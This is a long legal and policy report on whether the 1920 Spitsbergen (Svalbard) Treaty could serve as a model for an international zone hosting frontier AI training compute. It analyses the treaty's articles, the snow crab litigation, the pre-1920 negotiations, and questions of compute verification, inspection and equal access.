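# The Spitsbergen Treaty as a template for an international zone hosting frontier AI training compute

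## The 1920 bargain and the idea of a zone for AI training

The Spitsbergen Treaty, also called the Svalbard Treaty, is an agreement about a group of Arctic islands that no state owned before the First World War. Nine states signed it in Paris on 9 February 1920, and it came into force on 14 August 1925. It recognised Norway's sovereignty over the islands on two main conditions: nationals of every party may do business there on the same terms as Norwegians, and nobody may use the islands for war. More than 40 states now belong to the treaty.

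The treaty is relevant to AI because governments face a loosely similar problem with the data centres that train the most capable AI models. Many states want the benefits, rivals fear what the others may build, and no international body has authority over the sites. One possible answer is a compute zone, a territory under one state's sovereignty where companies from all parties could train models on equal terms, within agreed limits, and where inspectors could check what they do. The state with sovereignty would be the host state. The zone would be modelled on the treaty but could be located anywhere.

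Svalbard, as the archipelago is now called, lies about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole and covers some 61,000 square kilometres, twice the area of Belgium. Around 2,500 people live there, according to *Using the ATCM Model for Regulation of Scientific Research in Svalbard*. Longyearbyen is the main town, Ny-Ålesund is a research station, and a Russian state coal company runs the settlement of Barentsburg. No roads connect the three. Mining companies came for the coal in the early 1900s, and their arrival made the lack of a government a problem. The Norwegian state now owns 98.75 per cent of the land, according to the government's latest white paper on the islands. Foreigners do not need a visa to go there.

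### The bargain in three parts

Churchill and Ulfstein, in *The Disputed Maritime Zones Around Svalbard*, describe the islands before the war as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to no state. Diplomats first tried to set up a joint government, close to a condominium (a territory that two or more states rule together). When that failed, the peace conference gave the islands to one state, with conditions.

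The Norwegian government defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory and the exclusive right to make and enforce law there. The treaty grants Norway "full and absolute sovereignty" but attaches obligations. Writers often call the result limited sovereignty. Norway dislikes the implication and holds that the obligations limit only how it exercises its authority, and that no other state has any share in governing the territory.

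In return, nationals and companies of all parties may hunt, fish, mine, trade and run industrial or maritime businesses on the same terms as Norwegians. This equal access rule prohibits discrimination but leaves Norway free to regulate or even forbid an activity, provided it does so for everyone. The rule also covers only the listed activities, and Norway considers research, education and aviation to be outside it. A company training an AI model could describe the work about equally well as industry or research, so anyone drafting a treaty for a compute zone would have to settle in the text how to classify it.

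The last part of the bargain restricts military use. Norway may not build fortifications or allow naval bases, and the islands "may never be used for warlike purposes". The demilitarisation is only partial, since Norwegian naval vessels call there and Norway regards defensive measures as lawful.

The Svalbard Treaty gives the other parties no inspection right, meaning a legal right for a state or an agency to enter a site or see its records to check whether someone is keeping the rules. Norway enforces the conditions on itself and accepts no foreign public authority on the islands, so an official from another state would need Norway's consent to look inside a building. That was tolerable for coal mining and cod fishing but probably would not be for AI training between rivals, so the inspection rules for a compute zone have to come from another source.

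Arms control treaties offer several models for inspection. START I, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each side station inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle and container big enough to hide a banned item (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). New START, its successor, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges; Russia and the United States let it lapse in 2026. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a breach. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, warns that states have tended not to demand them when a great power backs the suspect. For an AI treaty, it proposes inspections that start automatically when measurements of computing look abnormal, so that no government has to make the accusation.

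### What inspectors would be looking at

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training starts with weights set roughly at random. The chips run a stretch of text through the model, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on narrower material, such as worked problems, in a stage called post-training. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model that matches or beats the best existing general-purpose models.

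Frontier AI training happens in large data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ* lists their contents as specialised hardware, memory, networking and software. They also need power supply and cooling, and "compute" usually refers to all of these together. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* puts the demand of a single training cluster at up to 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. Such a cluster would have hundreds of thousands of chips working in sync, and the Institute for Progress expects the largest to spread across several data centres, perhaps far apart. That complicates a treaty tied to a territory, since a training run could have only half its chips inside the boundary.

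Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, then by six. (For each fragment, each weight takes about two operations to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the correction.) A model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Policy papers use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick, and a fair figure for it is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a hundred thousand H100s would finish the run in a little under three months.

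Treaty drafters set limits on training in FLOP. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes a proposed agreement against superintelligence under which inspectors would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and it would cover any cluster with the power of 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban. The cluster of a hundred thousand would reach the ban in seven hours. MIRI's limits would therefore stop frontier training altogether, inside a zone or outside one. A zone built to host such training would need a far higher ceiling and would have to revise it as training grew. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory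 Board, reports that the compute used in frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that rate, a fixed limit would shrink a thousandfold relative to the frontier in five years.

The same scientists explain that compute attracts regulators because chips are physical objects that can be counted and are hard to hide in large numbers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that rules for frontier AI can focus on five to ten very large companies, although this assumes that progress will keep requiring more and more compute.

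All this gives a territorial treaty something to govern, but its hold over AI training would be weaker than its hold over coal mining. Coal companies came to Spitsbergen because the coal was there, whereas chips can go wherever there is power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, makes up the large majority of the cost of building a data centre, so cheap land or labour in a host state would save little. A year's delay costs an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price, and negotiating access to a treaty zone could easily take that long.

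The other difficulty is that a trained model, unlike the buildings used to produce it, can leave the zone in minutes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a visitor could carry out in a pocket.

### Three purposes that pull apart

Supporters of an international site for AI may want it to give access to states that have little compute of their own, to assure rivals that nobody is training beyond agreed limits, or to restrain military use. The Spitsbergen bargain is appealing partly because it seems to offer some of each, but a design that achieves one of these goals can fail completely at another.

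Access to computing power is the purpose closest to the treaty's language, and that access is very unequal. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges middle-sized "bridge powers" to pool their infrastructure, including for the expensive first stage of training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Sastry and colleagues that groups of states build large-scale compute for the Global South to use.

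Equal access in the 1920 sense would not give poorer states compute for AI training. The treaty entitles a national of any party to open a mine on Svalbard, but it does not supply the capital. Likewise, an equal right to build a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars is worth very little to a state that cannot pay for one. To help such states, a zone would have to reserve capacity for them or subsidise it, and a reserved share is a kind of privilege, which the treaty's rule of equality exists to exclude. Reading "equal" to allow such help seems to me too generous an interpretation of the original text, so a compute treaty would need its own clause.

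Assurance requires meters, inspectors and an agreed ceiling, but not equal access, so two rivals could get it from a site that admitted nobody else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and thinks some facts about compute can be checked now or soon, such as its amount, its location and its division between training and everyday use. But a zone gives assurance only about the chips inside it, and a state could follow the rules there while running its largest training job at home. To guard against this, the parties would also need to agree to do all training above a certain size in the zone, and have some way of finding chips elsewhere.

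Restricting military use is even harder, because the same frontier model can draft a contract or help plan an air strike. Devices that record a chip's power draw and its traffic with other chips reveal how much computing takes place, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that they cannot verify what the computing is for. A ban on soldiers and defence contractors in the zone would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would not stop an army from using model weights it obtained afterwards. Norway has faced a similar problem with satellite stations on Svalbard, where its rules cover the later use of the data as well as the antenna.

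The purposes can also conflict. Access spreads the ability to train powerful models to more states, and a government that joined for assurance may see each new tenant as another party to watch. ICT4Peace (2026) would avoid some of this conflict by limiting binding rules to extreme cross-border risks above a threshold of compute and capability, and leaving most of the rest voluntary or national. Under that approach, a compute zone would mainly serve assurance, and access would be offered to get other states to sign.

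### Whether anyone has proposed it

No published proposal appears to apply the Spitsbergen Treaty to AI. The compute zone in this report is therefore hypothetical, based on the law and history of Svalbard and on writing about the control of compute.

Most authors who look for a precedent turn to nuclear institutions. Belfield, for example, wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such international schemes are still concepts or in early negotiation, and that they rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. These schemes attach duties to states, firms or hardware wherever they are,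 whereas the Spitsbergen model attaches duties to a place.

Some ideas with similar names do concern places. The "special compute zones" proposed by the Institute for Progress and the Centre for Future Generations are American and European plans to build domestic data centres. A "digital embassy", the subject of the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), usually means a data centre in one country that operates partly under the law of another. This is almost the reverse of Svalbard, where foreigners come under the host's law. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a closer idea, neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together, though such joint control is more like a condominium.

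The closest proposal to an international zone for AI training is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors may inspect. Other states would accept the rules and receive data centres on their territory, use of the resulting AIs and a share of the wealth. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses a further step in which the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could then destroy the other's chips without striking the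 other's homeland.

Plan A includes foreign hosts, inspection and shared benefits, but offers much less detail on who governs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling a dispute short of destroying each other's compute. Kokotajlo's group replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. *5 Plan A scenarios*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, considers a single joint site instead, and expects that it would be easier to monitor but harder to run, and that agreeing on a location would be difficult. The 1920 treaty is useful here because it names one state to govern the territory.

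The host of an AI zone would also be in a different position from Norway. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states that would bargain for themselves, and that data centres deliberately left open to attack might tempt someone to strike early. Norway, by contrast, asked for Spitsbergen at the peace conference and offered rights to foreigners as part of its case. A state that already owns the land where others want to build has less to gain from such a treaty, and would presumably want something else in return for admitting foreign inspectors.

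## What the treaty says and how it has been read

The *Treaty between Norway, The United States of America, Denmark, France, Italy, Japan*... (1920) is short, with ten articles and an annex on old land claims. Most of the later disputes concern a few phrases in the first three articles and a procedure in the eighth.

### Sovereignty and equal rights

In Article 1 the parties recognise Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" over every island between 10° and 35° east and between 74° and 81° north, "subject to the stipulations of the present Treaty". That last phrase is the source of the dispute over whether the treaty limits Norway's sovereignty. Fred K. Nielsen, who negotiated for the United States, took Norway's side from the start. He wrote in *The Solution of the Spitsbergen Question* (1920) that once the drafters had abandoned international administration, it was proper to avoid clauses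 that would leave Norway with a "limited sovereignty". He compared the equal-rights clauses to those in ordinary commercial treaties.

The argument matters because it decides who holds the powers that the treaty does not mention. Norway holds them if it has normal sovereignty limited only by its promises in the treaty, but they are open to dispute if other states granted it only a partial title. A compute treaty would leave many powers unmentioned, because nobody can foresee everything companies will do with a data centre, so its drafters would be wise to state who holds any powers it does not list.

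Jensen (2020) argues in *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty* that Norway may not transfer the islands to another state or abandon them without the other parties' consent, because those parties agreed only to Norwegian sovereignty. This restriction is unusual, and it gives Norway something close to a duty to govern the islands.

Under Article 2, ships and nationals of all parties have equal rights to fish and hunt on the islands and in their "territorial waters". Norway may restrict fishing and hunting to protect animals and plants, so long as the restrictions apply to everyone without favouring anyone, directly or indirectly.

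Article 3 contains the main equal-access provisions. Nationals of all parties may enter the waters, fjords and ports "for any reason or object whatever". Subject to local laws, they may carry on "all maritime, industrial, mining and commercial operations" on a footing of "absolute equality". The article also forbids monopolies for any enterprise. A compute zone that copied this clause could not restrict computing to one operator at one site, though inspectors would probably find that arrangement easiest to watch.

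The last paragraph of Article 3 would cause more trouble. It forbids restricting exports of goods to one party more heavily than exports of similar goods to another party or any other destination. The drafters presumably had coal in mind. The parties include the United States, China, Russia and North Korea, so on a literal reading a company could ship AI chips from Svalbard to any of them on the same terms as to Oslo. UN sanctions would still apply, because the Norwegian Government's *Framework under international law*, a chapter of its 2016 white paper, gives binding Security Council decisions precedence over other treaty duties. Export controls agreed among a few allies would not have that precedence. It is also unclear whether model weights are "goods". They seem to be when shipped on a drive, but may not be when downloaded.

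Two shorter articles deal with communications and property. Article 4 requires Norway to open public wireless stations to ships of all flags and nationals of all parties on equal terms, and lets landowners run wireless equipment for their own business. In 1920 wireless was the only quick link to the outside world, so whoever controlled it could have made equal trading rights worthless. A modern zone would need a similar rule for fibre cables, which Article 4 does not mention. Article 7 guarantees equal treatment in acquiring and using property, including mineral rights, and permits expropriation only for public purposes and with proper compensation.

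Article 5 has largely not been carried out. It endorses an international weather station, which a later convention was to organise, and provides that further conventions "shall also be concluded" on the conditions for scientific work. According to Jensen, no state has proposed a research convention. The Norwegian government now considers such agreements no longer relevant and regulates research itself. If the drafters of a compute treaty leave inspection, the hardest subject, to a later protocol, it could fall to the host state by default, as research did on Svalbard.

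### Mining rules, taxes and a commission that never met

Article 8, on coal mining, is the only article that gave the other parties a collective say in how Norway governs the islands. It required Norway to issue mining regulations that gave no privileges to the state or to any party's nationals and that protected miners' pay and welfare. Taxes had to be spent on the islands and could not exceed what was needed there.

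The treaty also caps the duty on exported minerals at 1 per cent of their value for the first 100,000 tons. If coal sells for 50 a ton, in any currency, that quantity is worth 5,000,000 and the duty can be at most 50,000. Above 100,000 tons the duty is to be "proportionately diminished", but the treaty gives no formula. If the rate falls in proportion to total tonnage, the duty on 200,000 tons would be half a per cent of 10,000,000, which is again 50,000, so the total would never rise above that. If only the extra tons get a lower rate, the total keeps growing, but more slowly. Either way, the duty could not make the host rich. A compute zone could also limit the host's revenue, but it could not use the same tonnage-based duty, because a trained model has no tonnage and no market price at export.

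The procedure for adopting the mining rules is more useful as a model. Norway had to send its draft to the other parties three months before the rules took effect. If any of them proposed changes, the proposals went to a commission with one representative from each state. The commission had to decide by majority within three months of its first meeting, but Norway would call that meeting and the article sets no deadline for calling it. The wording also leaves unclear whether Norway has a seat. With today's 44 parties, a majority would be 23 votes if it does and 22 if it doesn't.

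Norway's sovereignty depended on completing the mining regulations, because under Article 10 the rest of the treaty came into force only when they did. Norway therefore had a strong reason to settle the operating rules with the islands' future users, who had the most influence before it took possession. The same sequence would suit a compute zone, where a host might otherwise accept the benefits first and negotiate about meters and inspectors afterwards.

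The commission seems to have worked mainly as a threat. Jensen recounts that Norway negotiated its draft with Sweden and Britain before circulating a revised version in September 1921. The Netherlands and Denmark objected, but withdrew their objections after Norway warned that it would refer the matter to the commission.

The treaty does not say how the rules can be changed. Norway has adjusted the fees in its 1925 Mining Code three times for inflation. The Soviet Union protested in 1971 and 1987 that no provision could change without the other parties' approval. Nobody protested at the adjustment that took effect in January 1993. Jensen infers from this that states accept minor changes, but Russia's silence a year after the Soviet collapse is weak evidence of consent. If the Soviet view were right, a single party could permanently block changes to the code, which would be tolerable for coal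 mining but unworkable for a limit on training compute.

The scope of the tax limits is also somewhat uncertain. Jensen summarises Article 8 as a general rule that taxes collected on Svalbard must benefit Svalbard. The Norwegian Government's *Frameworks and policy instruments*, a chapter of its latest white paper, says that the article's wording applies specifically to mining. Norway keeps other taxes low too, but describes that as a policy choice.

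### Military limits, new members and old claims

Article 9 sets the military limits, and Norway interprets each term narrowly. The Norwegian Government defines a fortification as a structure reinforced to withstand attack and usually equipped for artillery, so a building can have military importance without being a fortification. It defines a naval base as a permanent installation for stationing and supplying warships. The ban on warlike use binds every party, and Norway has a special duty to enforce it.

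The scope of that ban is less settled. The Norwegian Government wrote in 2016 that Article 9 banned only bases, fortifications, acts of war and activities for the purpose of waging war. The newer white paper refers to activities with "warlike purposes", which could include more. Both documents place the islands under NATO's collective defence guarantee. Jensen considers it doubtful whether Norway could lawfully use Svalbard to defend the mainland in a war. If the parties still cannot agree after a century whether such use is "warlike", the term would be a poor guide to which uses of AI models to ban, since most models have some dual use.

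Any state can join under Article 10 by notifying the French government, which informs the other parties. No vote is held. The other powers did not yet recognise Russia's government when the treaty was drafted, so it gave Russian nationals and companies the same rights as everyone else until Moscow could join, which it did in 1935. North Korea joined in 2016. Jensen asks whether states that join now, having given up nothing in 1920, are entitled to equal rights, but in practice the Norwegian government does not discriminate even against nationals of states outside the treaty. Open membership helped Norway gain recognition of its title quickly. In a compute zone, it would let any government obtain tenancy rights without first accepting inspection at home.

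The annex is the most detailed part of the treaty and the closest it comes to a working institution. Before 1920 people had staked out land that no state governed, so no legal system recognised their titles. Under the annex, governments had three months to send their nationals' claims to a commissioner, a Danish lawyer or judge, with a map and a deposit of one penny an acre, or about £417 for 100,000 acres. The commissioner approved the clear cases. Disputed claims went to a tribunal in Copenhagen, where each government with an unresolved claim appointed an arbitrator and the commissioner broke ties. The tribunal had to consider when the claimant first occupied the land, when he notified his government and how far he had developed it, allowing for the war. Norway then had three months to issue the title, and claims that had not gone through the process lapsed permanently.

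The treaty gave investors already on the islands neutral judges, a deadline and secure title. Companies that already own chips and data centres would probably expect similar terms before accepting a new regime.

### What the treaty leaves out

The commissioner could also demand documents and order "investigations to be carried out on the spot". This power is the closest the treaty comes to an inspection right, but it covered only land claims and ended when those claims were settled.

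*Time to Strengthen the 1920 Svalbard Treaty* (Bouffard, 2026) proposes a registry of technical infrastructure on the islands, with inspections on equal terms for all, which fits the treaty's rule of equality. Norway would learn more about what foreigners have installed, but foreign governments would gain little assurance about Norway. Rivals sharing a compute zone would want assurance about the host as well as each other.

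The treaty also has no standing body. The commission in Article 8 exists only when someone objects to draft mining rules, and the Copenhagen tribunal dealt only with land. No court has general jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty. When Latvia urged the European Commission to sue Norway over fishing rights, the Commission listed the obstacles in a letter that Jensen summarises: the treaty has no procedure for disputes, the procedures in the law of the sea did not fit the question, the European Union (EU) cannot appear before the International Court of Justice, and arbitration would need Norway's agreement.

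The treaty also has no exit clause. According to Jensen, Norway could not withdraw alone without bringing down the whole treaty, because the rest of it depends on Norwegian sovereignty. The lack of an exit has probably helped the treaty last. In an AI treaty, however, it might discourage states from joining, since few governments would commit indefinitely to rules about a technology that changes every few months.

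### Norway's reading and the objections to it

Norway's view that equal access leaves it free to regulate has met objections from several sides. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reaffirmed this view when it rejected a diplomatic note of July 2020, telling the EU that even in territorial waters, an equal right to fish is not an unconditional one. Jensen made the same point about enforcement in September 2026, after Norway arrested a Russian ship. He told Bye (2026), in *Russian Ship Arrested on Svalbard*, that Article 3 grants equal treatment and not "immunity from Norwegian law enforcement".

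The text gives Norway good support, since Article 3 makes business rights "subject to the observance of local laws and regulations". But the same sentence also says foreigners may operate "without impediment", and a rule that formally applies to everyone can still hurt mainly one group. Article 2 addresses this problem by forbidding "indirect" favours. Article 3 does not use that word, though its requirement of "absolute equality" may well rule out indirect favours too.

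Russia's complaints are largely of this kind. Jensen reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote to his Norwegian counterpart in February 2020 to object to limits on helicopter flights, the spread of nature reserves and the procedures for deporting Russians. Lavrov asked for talks, and Norway refused to discuss how it governs its own territory. Norway has the stronger case on the duty to consult, because the treaty requires consultation only over draft mining rules. It is fair to ask whether a particular nature reserve is larger than conservation requires, but the treaty gives only Norway the authority to decide.

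The parties divide differently over Norway's view that equal access does not cover research. Article 5 supports Norway's position, since the drafters would hardly have promised separate conventions on science if they thought Article 3 already covered it. Some states, including China, hold that equal treatment covers research. Their best textual argument is probably the right to enter "for any reason or object whatever", but that phrase applies to entry, and the list of protected operations comes after it. Norway seems to be right about the text. It has nonetheless welcomed foreign scientists since the 1960s, but it regards this as a choice and could presumably change its policy.

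### The snow crab case

The sharpest dispute is over where the treaty's equal rights apply. In 1920 a state governed a narrow strip of sea along its coast, and the sea beyond was open to all. Later law gave coastal states exclusive rights to the resources of the continental shelf, the seabed beyond that strip, and allowed them economic zones reaching 200 nautical miles from shore. The treaty mentions neither. Norway holds that equal rights end at the edge of the territorial sea, now 12 nautical miles from shore, and that it has exclusive rights to the shelf beyond. The European Union (2016) told Norway that Articles 2 and 3 guarantee "equal and non-discriminatory access" on the shelf as well, a position it traces to 1977. Radio Canada International's *Norway and EU clash over rights to resource-rich waters around Svalbard* (2018) reports that Alain Cadec, who chaired the European Parliament's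 fisheries committee, argued the same, and that 23 EU members are parties to the treaty.

A Latvian company, SIA North Star, brought the question to court. It had caught snow crab in the Barents Sea since 2014, and its ship *Senator* carried an EU licence that Norway did not accept. The Norwegian coast guard ordered the ship to shore in 2017. In 2019 Norway's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the company and the captain without deciding how far the treaty extends, because a Norwegian who fished without a permit would have been punished too. North Star then applied for permits for three ships. Norway refused because only Norwegian vessels and companies were eligible. The refusal openly discriminated by nationality, so the case depended on whether the treaty applied where North Star wanted to fish.

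In *HR-2023-491-P*, delivered on 20 March 2023, all fifteen justices of the Supreme Court of Norway who heard the case sided with the state. Justice Ringnes began with Article 1 and found that it contains no general principle of equality. On that reading, Norway must respect the rights listed in the other articles, and "the residual rights lie with Norway". North Star therefore had to base its claim on Article 2 or 3.

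Article 2 applies in "territorial waters". The court found that states around 1920 used the phrase for a bounded strip of sea near the coast, where the coastal state had much the same authority as on its land. Its sources included fisheries conventions of 1882 and 1901 and an aviation convention of 1919. A state has certain exclusive rights on the continental shelf but no sovereignty over it. The court did not read "waters" in Article 3 more broadly.

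North Star argued that the meaning of the words should change as the law develops. The court accepted that this can happen if the parties intended it, or must have intended it, and if the words allow it. Its example was an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about navigation on a river for *comercio*. The International Court of Justice decided in 2009 that this general word had come to include carrying passengers for profit, but that it still excluded non-commercial trips such as government services. The area covered by "territorial waters" had also grown once, in 2004, when Norway widened its territorial sea around Svalbard from 4 to 12 nautical miles and equal rights widened with it. But that change only added more of the same kind of sea area. The justices held that including the shelf would amend the treaty, which only the parties can do.

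The company's strongest argument was that the parties had promised an "equitable regime" in the preamble, and that if Norway owned the shelf only because it owned the islands, it seemed unfair for Norway to keep the shelf's wealth to itself. The court conceded that this could favour North Star, but answered that the parties had tied equality to particular activities and places when they could have made it a general condition covering all future resources. It added that a single manager might be better for stability in such a sensitive region. North Star also called it absurd that Norway should have more freedom far from shore than close to it, since the law of the sea generally gives coastal states less freedom farther out. The court replied that the oddity came from later law outside the treaty. It dismissed the appeal but did not make the company pay costs, because the case raised questions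 of principle.

The court acknowledged that scholars had been divided for decades. Jensen, writing before the ruling, set out the precedents on each side. In two old arbitrations, the arbitrators found that oil concessions covering the territorial waters of Abu Dhabi and Qatar did not extend to the shelf when the rulers later acquired rights there. In 1989 a tribunal likewise declined to apply a boundary agreement between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal to an economic zone that did not exist when it was signed. On the other side, the International Court of Justice decided in 1978 that a Greek reservation about "territorial status" had come to include the shelf. Norway's justices thought that phrase more open-ended than "territorial waters". Örebech, in *The Geographic Scope of the Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty*, suggests that the question has to be answered separately for each term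 of the treaty.

Moscow has also argued that Norway may not create a fisheries zone around Svalbard at all. Jensen rejects this claim more firmly, because nothing in the treaty forbids such a zone. In 2015 Russia argued instead that the treaty governed three Norwegian oil blocks because they lay on Svalbard's shelf. That argument is close to the EU's position and hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier insistence that the waters above the shelf were high seas.

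The judgment is persuasive on the wording but less so on fairness, where the court admitted that the treaty's purpose supported both sides and then relied on the text. Norway's court was also ruling on Norway's own obligations, and its judgment does not bind the other states. The ruling matters well beyond crab because the same rule covers oil and minerals on the shelf, as Fouche notes in *In case affecting oil, Norway supreme court says EU ships cannot fish*. IntraFish's *Norway court rules snow crab fishing off-limits for non-Norwegian vessels* (2023) raised the possibility that a state would take Norway to The Hague. The EU has instead kept writing diplomatic notes. Its member states approved another in October 2023, according to Agence Europe (2023), and the Council of the European Union's *Note Verbale to Norway* (2026) shows them revising a further draft in January 2026.

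In a compute treaty, the meaning of a term as specific as "data centre" or "chip" could stay fixed, like that of "territorial waters", while companies move their training to an arrangement the drafters had not imagined. General words such as *comercio* adapt better to change, but they give more discretion to whoever interprets them.

### A training data centre on Svalbard today

Suppose a company from India, which is a party to the treaty, wants to build a data centre near Longyearbyen to train a large AI model that it will sell. The islands could not supply enough electricity for a frontier cluster, but the legal position is the same for a small one.

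The company's engineers can enter under Article 3 and need no work permits. Norway may check their identities and expel people who cannot support themselves, provided that nationality is not the reason. Land is harder to obtain. Article 7 entitles the company to equal treatment in acquiring property, but it does not oblige anyone to sell, and the state owns nearly all the land. Only about 760 square kilometres belong to others, including some owned by the Russian coal company. The state could decline to lease land to anybody for data centres, but it would breach the treaty if it leased a site to a Norwegian competitor and refused the Indian company because of its nationality.

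Norwegian law would apply to the building, though less of it than on the mainland. According to the Norwegian Government, private and criminal law extend to Svalbard automatically, while most public law applies only where lawmakers have specifically provided for it. A new Norwegian statute on AI would not apply to the site unless it named Svalbard clearly enough. The EEA Agreement, which brings EU rules into Norwegian law, does not cover Svalbard. Norway could adopt the substance of EU rules there on its own, but not the parts that depend on binding cooperation between national regulators. The company might therefore face fewer AI rules in Longyearbyen than in Oslo, but the EU's AI Act would still apply if the company sold the model in the EU.

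Norway taxes wages on the islands at 8 per cent, rising to 22 per cent on high incomes, and taxes the profits of any company that does business there for 30 days in a row. If Article 8 concerns mining, as Norway holds, the treaty would not stop it from raising taxes on data centres and spending the money on the mainland. Norway would still have to tax Norwegian companies at the same rate.

An AI data centre is neither a naval base nor a fortification, so Article 9 would not forbid building one, though it could restrict what the chips are used for. Norway could forbid military use of models trained there, much as it restricts the use of data from satellite stations on the islands.

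Norway could therefore lawfully refuse the project in several ways. It could ban data centres throughout the islands, protect the site as a nature reserve, or set a power limit too low for any training cluster. It could not license a single national champion, because the treaty bans monopolies. The legality of a refusal on security grounds is less clear. Norway would say that it was judging the risk rather than the applicant's nationality, but if every refused applicant came from the same two or three countries, their governments would have reason to doubt it.

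The distinction between commerce and research matters only when Norway wants to choose between applicants, because a general ban is lawful in either case. If Norway admits a Norwegian company and rejects the Indian one because of its nationality, the rejection breaches Article 3 when the work is industrial or commercial. On Norway's reading, the same rejection does not breach the article when the work is research, but China would dispute that.

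The company would have a good claim to be doing business. "Industrial" and "commercial", much like *comercio*, are general words in a treaty without an end date, and they easily cover training a model for sale, even though nobody in 1920 could have pictured it. By the same reasoning, they would probably not cover a university or government laboratory that trained a model and sold nothing. Most AI companies do both kinds of work. An early experimental run may produce only a paper, and a later run on the same chips may produce the product. The company would have an incentive to call all of it commerce after the fact, and a reluctant host would have an incentive to call it research.

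The company's claim could fail because of where it puts its chips. On a barge 11 nautical miles from shore, the company would still be in territorial waters and entitled to equality, but on the Supreme Court's reading it would lose that right at 13 miles.

If Norway refused the permit and the company thought the refusal discriminatory, it could sue in a Norwegian court, as North Star did. In that case, the state argued that the treaty creates duties between governments and gives private companies no rights they can enforce against Norwegian law. The court did not need to decide this, so the question remains open. India could protest through diplomatic channels. North Star also sought damages from an international arbitration panel under an investment treaty between Norway and Latvia. The Indian company could do the same only if India had a similar treaty with Norway. Such a panel can award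 money but cannot order Norway to issue the permit.

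## Why joint rule was rejected: the negotiations of 1910 to 1920

The treaty put Norway in charge of Svalbard, so a foreign company with a grievance there depends mostly on Norwegian courts and ministries. Governments first considered ruling the islands jointly, and held three conferences on this between 1910 and 1914. They accepted a single sovereign only after those talks had failed and a world war had removed two of the main participants. The negotiations are useful evidence about which arrangements rival states will accept for a place they all want to use.

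### Coal without a government

According to Arlov's *Mining for Sovereignty?* (2022), companies and prospectors staked more than a hundred claims on Spitsbergen between 1900 and 1920. They reported the claims to their own governments and paid no tax. But no authority could confirm that they owned the land, and courts in their home countries rarely had jurisdiction over what happened on Spitsbergen.

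A quarrel at Green Harbour in 1909 and 1910 shows the difficulty. The American firm Ayer and Longyear said it had marked its land there since 1905. A Norwegian syndicate led by F. Hjorth claimed part of the same shore and produced a declaration by three men that they had found nobody else's posts when they arrived in June 1909. According to *America in Spitsbergen Bind 2* (2026), a history of the American venture, the firm's manager warned Hjorth that any further trespass would be at his own peril. Hjorth answered that he would keep men on the land summer and winter until someone settled the matter, and leave the rest to the Norwegian foreign ministry. Both sides had witnesses, but there was no judge to hear them, so the best strategy was to occupy the land.

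Labour disputes were more dangerous. Rossi (2016) recounts in *A Unique International Problem* that Norwegian miners working for foreign companies went on strike in 1906, and that at one point an English company asked the Royal Navy for help. In 1917 Norwegian soldiers helped a Norwegian company put down another strike, although Norway had no right to police the islands.

### The plans for joint rule

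In 1907 Norway asked the other interested states to agree on rules that would leave the islands without an owner. Two years later it offered to administer them on everyone's behalf, without claiming sovereignty. Russia and Sweden suspected a bid for territory, according to Arlov, and Norway ended up drafting a plan with them. The three countries met in Kristiania, now Oslo, in the summer of 1910 and again in January 1912.

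The three states planned for a Svalbard Commission to govern the islands, with each state chairing it in turn. The idea came from the New Hebrides in the Pacific, which Britain and France ruled together. The draft declared that the islands would stay *terra nullius* and that no state could annex them. It also provided for an international police force, with taxes on mining claims to cover the costs.

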